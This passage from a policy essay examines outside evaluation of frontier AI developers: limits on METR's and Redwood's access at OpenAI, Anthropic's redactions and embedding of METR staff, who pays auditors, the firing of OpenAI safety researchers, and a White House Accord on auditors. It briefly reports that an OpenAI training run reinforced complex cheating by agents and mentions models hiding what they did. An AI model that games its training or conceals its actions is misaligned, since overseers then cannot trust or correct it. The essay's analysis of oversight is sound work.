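| Research acceleration, November | Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

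### Access depends on permission

OpenAI decided which questions METR and Redwood could investigate. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope left out how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI discussed this in its own account and admitted that a training run had reinforced complex cheating, but METR and Redwood could not check that account. A regulator hoping to prevent another attack would most want to understand the training.

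A thorough investigation would need much more access. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Developers don't have to agree to any of this.

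Companies can also withhold findings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argued in September against evaluators who only deliver a verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wanted evaluators to publish their evidence so that rival companies could learn from it, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

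METR's November report fell well short of that standard. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying that confidential details could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, much as they would have to trust an intelligence agency's.

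An important difference is that METR could still tell the public that Anthropic had redacted evidence and list the kinds of evidence. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this proposal, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

On 15 October, shortly before that report came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team wider, "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in the company's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

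The comparison with bank supervisors makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and during its autumn assessment Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

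But Gyges underrates what an evaluator can do with publicity alone. METR criticised Anthropic's safety reasoning in May, October and November, and the company kept inviting it back. The invitations may stop, especially if a finding threatens a product launch or a share price, which is when a law guaranteeing access would matter most.

Better technology could remove one excuse for refusing outside evaluators access to models. Developers don't want to hand over a model's parameters, and evaluators don't want to reveal test questions that developers could train on. MINT Research describes an August trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google tried to solve this problem. Both sides sent their encrypted secrets to a protected section of a computer, which would run only code that both had approved. AVERI tested a small Gemini model there without showing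 Google the questions or seeing the model's parameters. The trial was imperfect because Google's own services verified the protected hardware and AVERI could not inspect all the code. Nobody published a safety score from the trial.

### Who should pay?

METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation or from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. These are good policies for small nonprofits, but they would be hard to keep if the law required a full assessment of every very large developer, because donors would have to pay for the whole industry's audits.

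In finance, companies pay for their own audits, with mixed results. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors.

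Credit-rating agencies are a more worrying precedent, because from the 1970s federal rules relied on ratings from agencies that regulators recognised. Banks selling bonds needed those ratings, and they chose and paid the agencies that issued them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. IVOs could face a similar problem, since developers would need an assessment from a licensed body and could switch to another body if they disliked the result.

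Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". A two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence for it. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to other factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. A similar rule would strengthen the FRONTIER Act, although random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent evaluators, which AI doesn't have yet.

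Besides money, job offers and personal ties can create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's November team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic because of their personal ties. Because the field is small, strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

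Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but in 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms. This gives Accenture a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, a position uncomfortably close to Andersen's at Enron.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees to speak to them frankly. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was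 how he communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who may share what, and a researcher can break those rules for good reasons. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished carelessness or candour, but the effect on other employees is the same either way. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and a cautious colleague might well decide to tell METR only what a manager had approved.

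This is a problem for Leicht's plan, because interviews were an important part of METR's best-resourced assessment. A law that requires outside assessments could also protect employees who answer an assessor's questions, even when the answers include trade secrets. Companies that already intend to be open with their evaluators would lose little by accepting that protection.

### The White House Accord

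On 29 September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says one of these commits them to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

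The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they will choose without knowing exactly what the auditors will have to check. They also had only four weeks from the announcement to do it, which favours organisations they already know. For Anthropic that could mean METR or Accenture, two very different choices. An accounting or consulting firm can confirm that a company followed its procedures, but it takes much rarer skills to judge whether those procedures would catch a model that was hiding what it did.

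Leicht could reasonably count the Accord as progress. Six leading AI companies have promised to let outsiders examine them, which no federal law requires. Officials have chosen to rely on private auditors instead of a government agency, which fits his belief that many officials don't want to examine the companies themselves.

But so far, the Accord spreads the work of oversight more than the authority. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that set the December deadline. If it also decides what counts as an adequate audit, private auditors will be enforcing standards that the executive branch wrote without Congress. The companies' consent is also less free than "voluntary" implies, since they all saw what happened to Fable 5.

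Who receives the auditors' reports will probably matter more than who writes them. If the reports went only to the task force, the intelligence community would learn more about the companies, but Congress and the public would not. Publishing the reports, even heavily redacted, would let other experts challenge both the companies and the officials. Illinois will require developers to publish at least a summary of each audit, but not until 2028.
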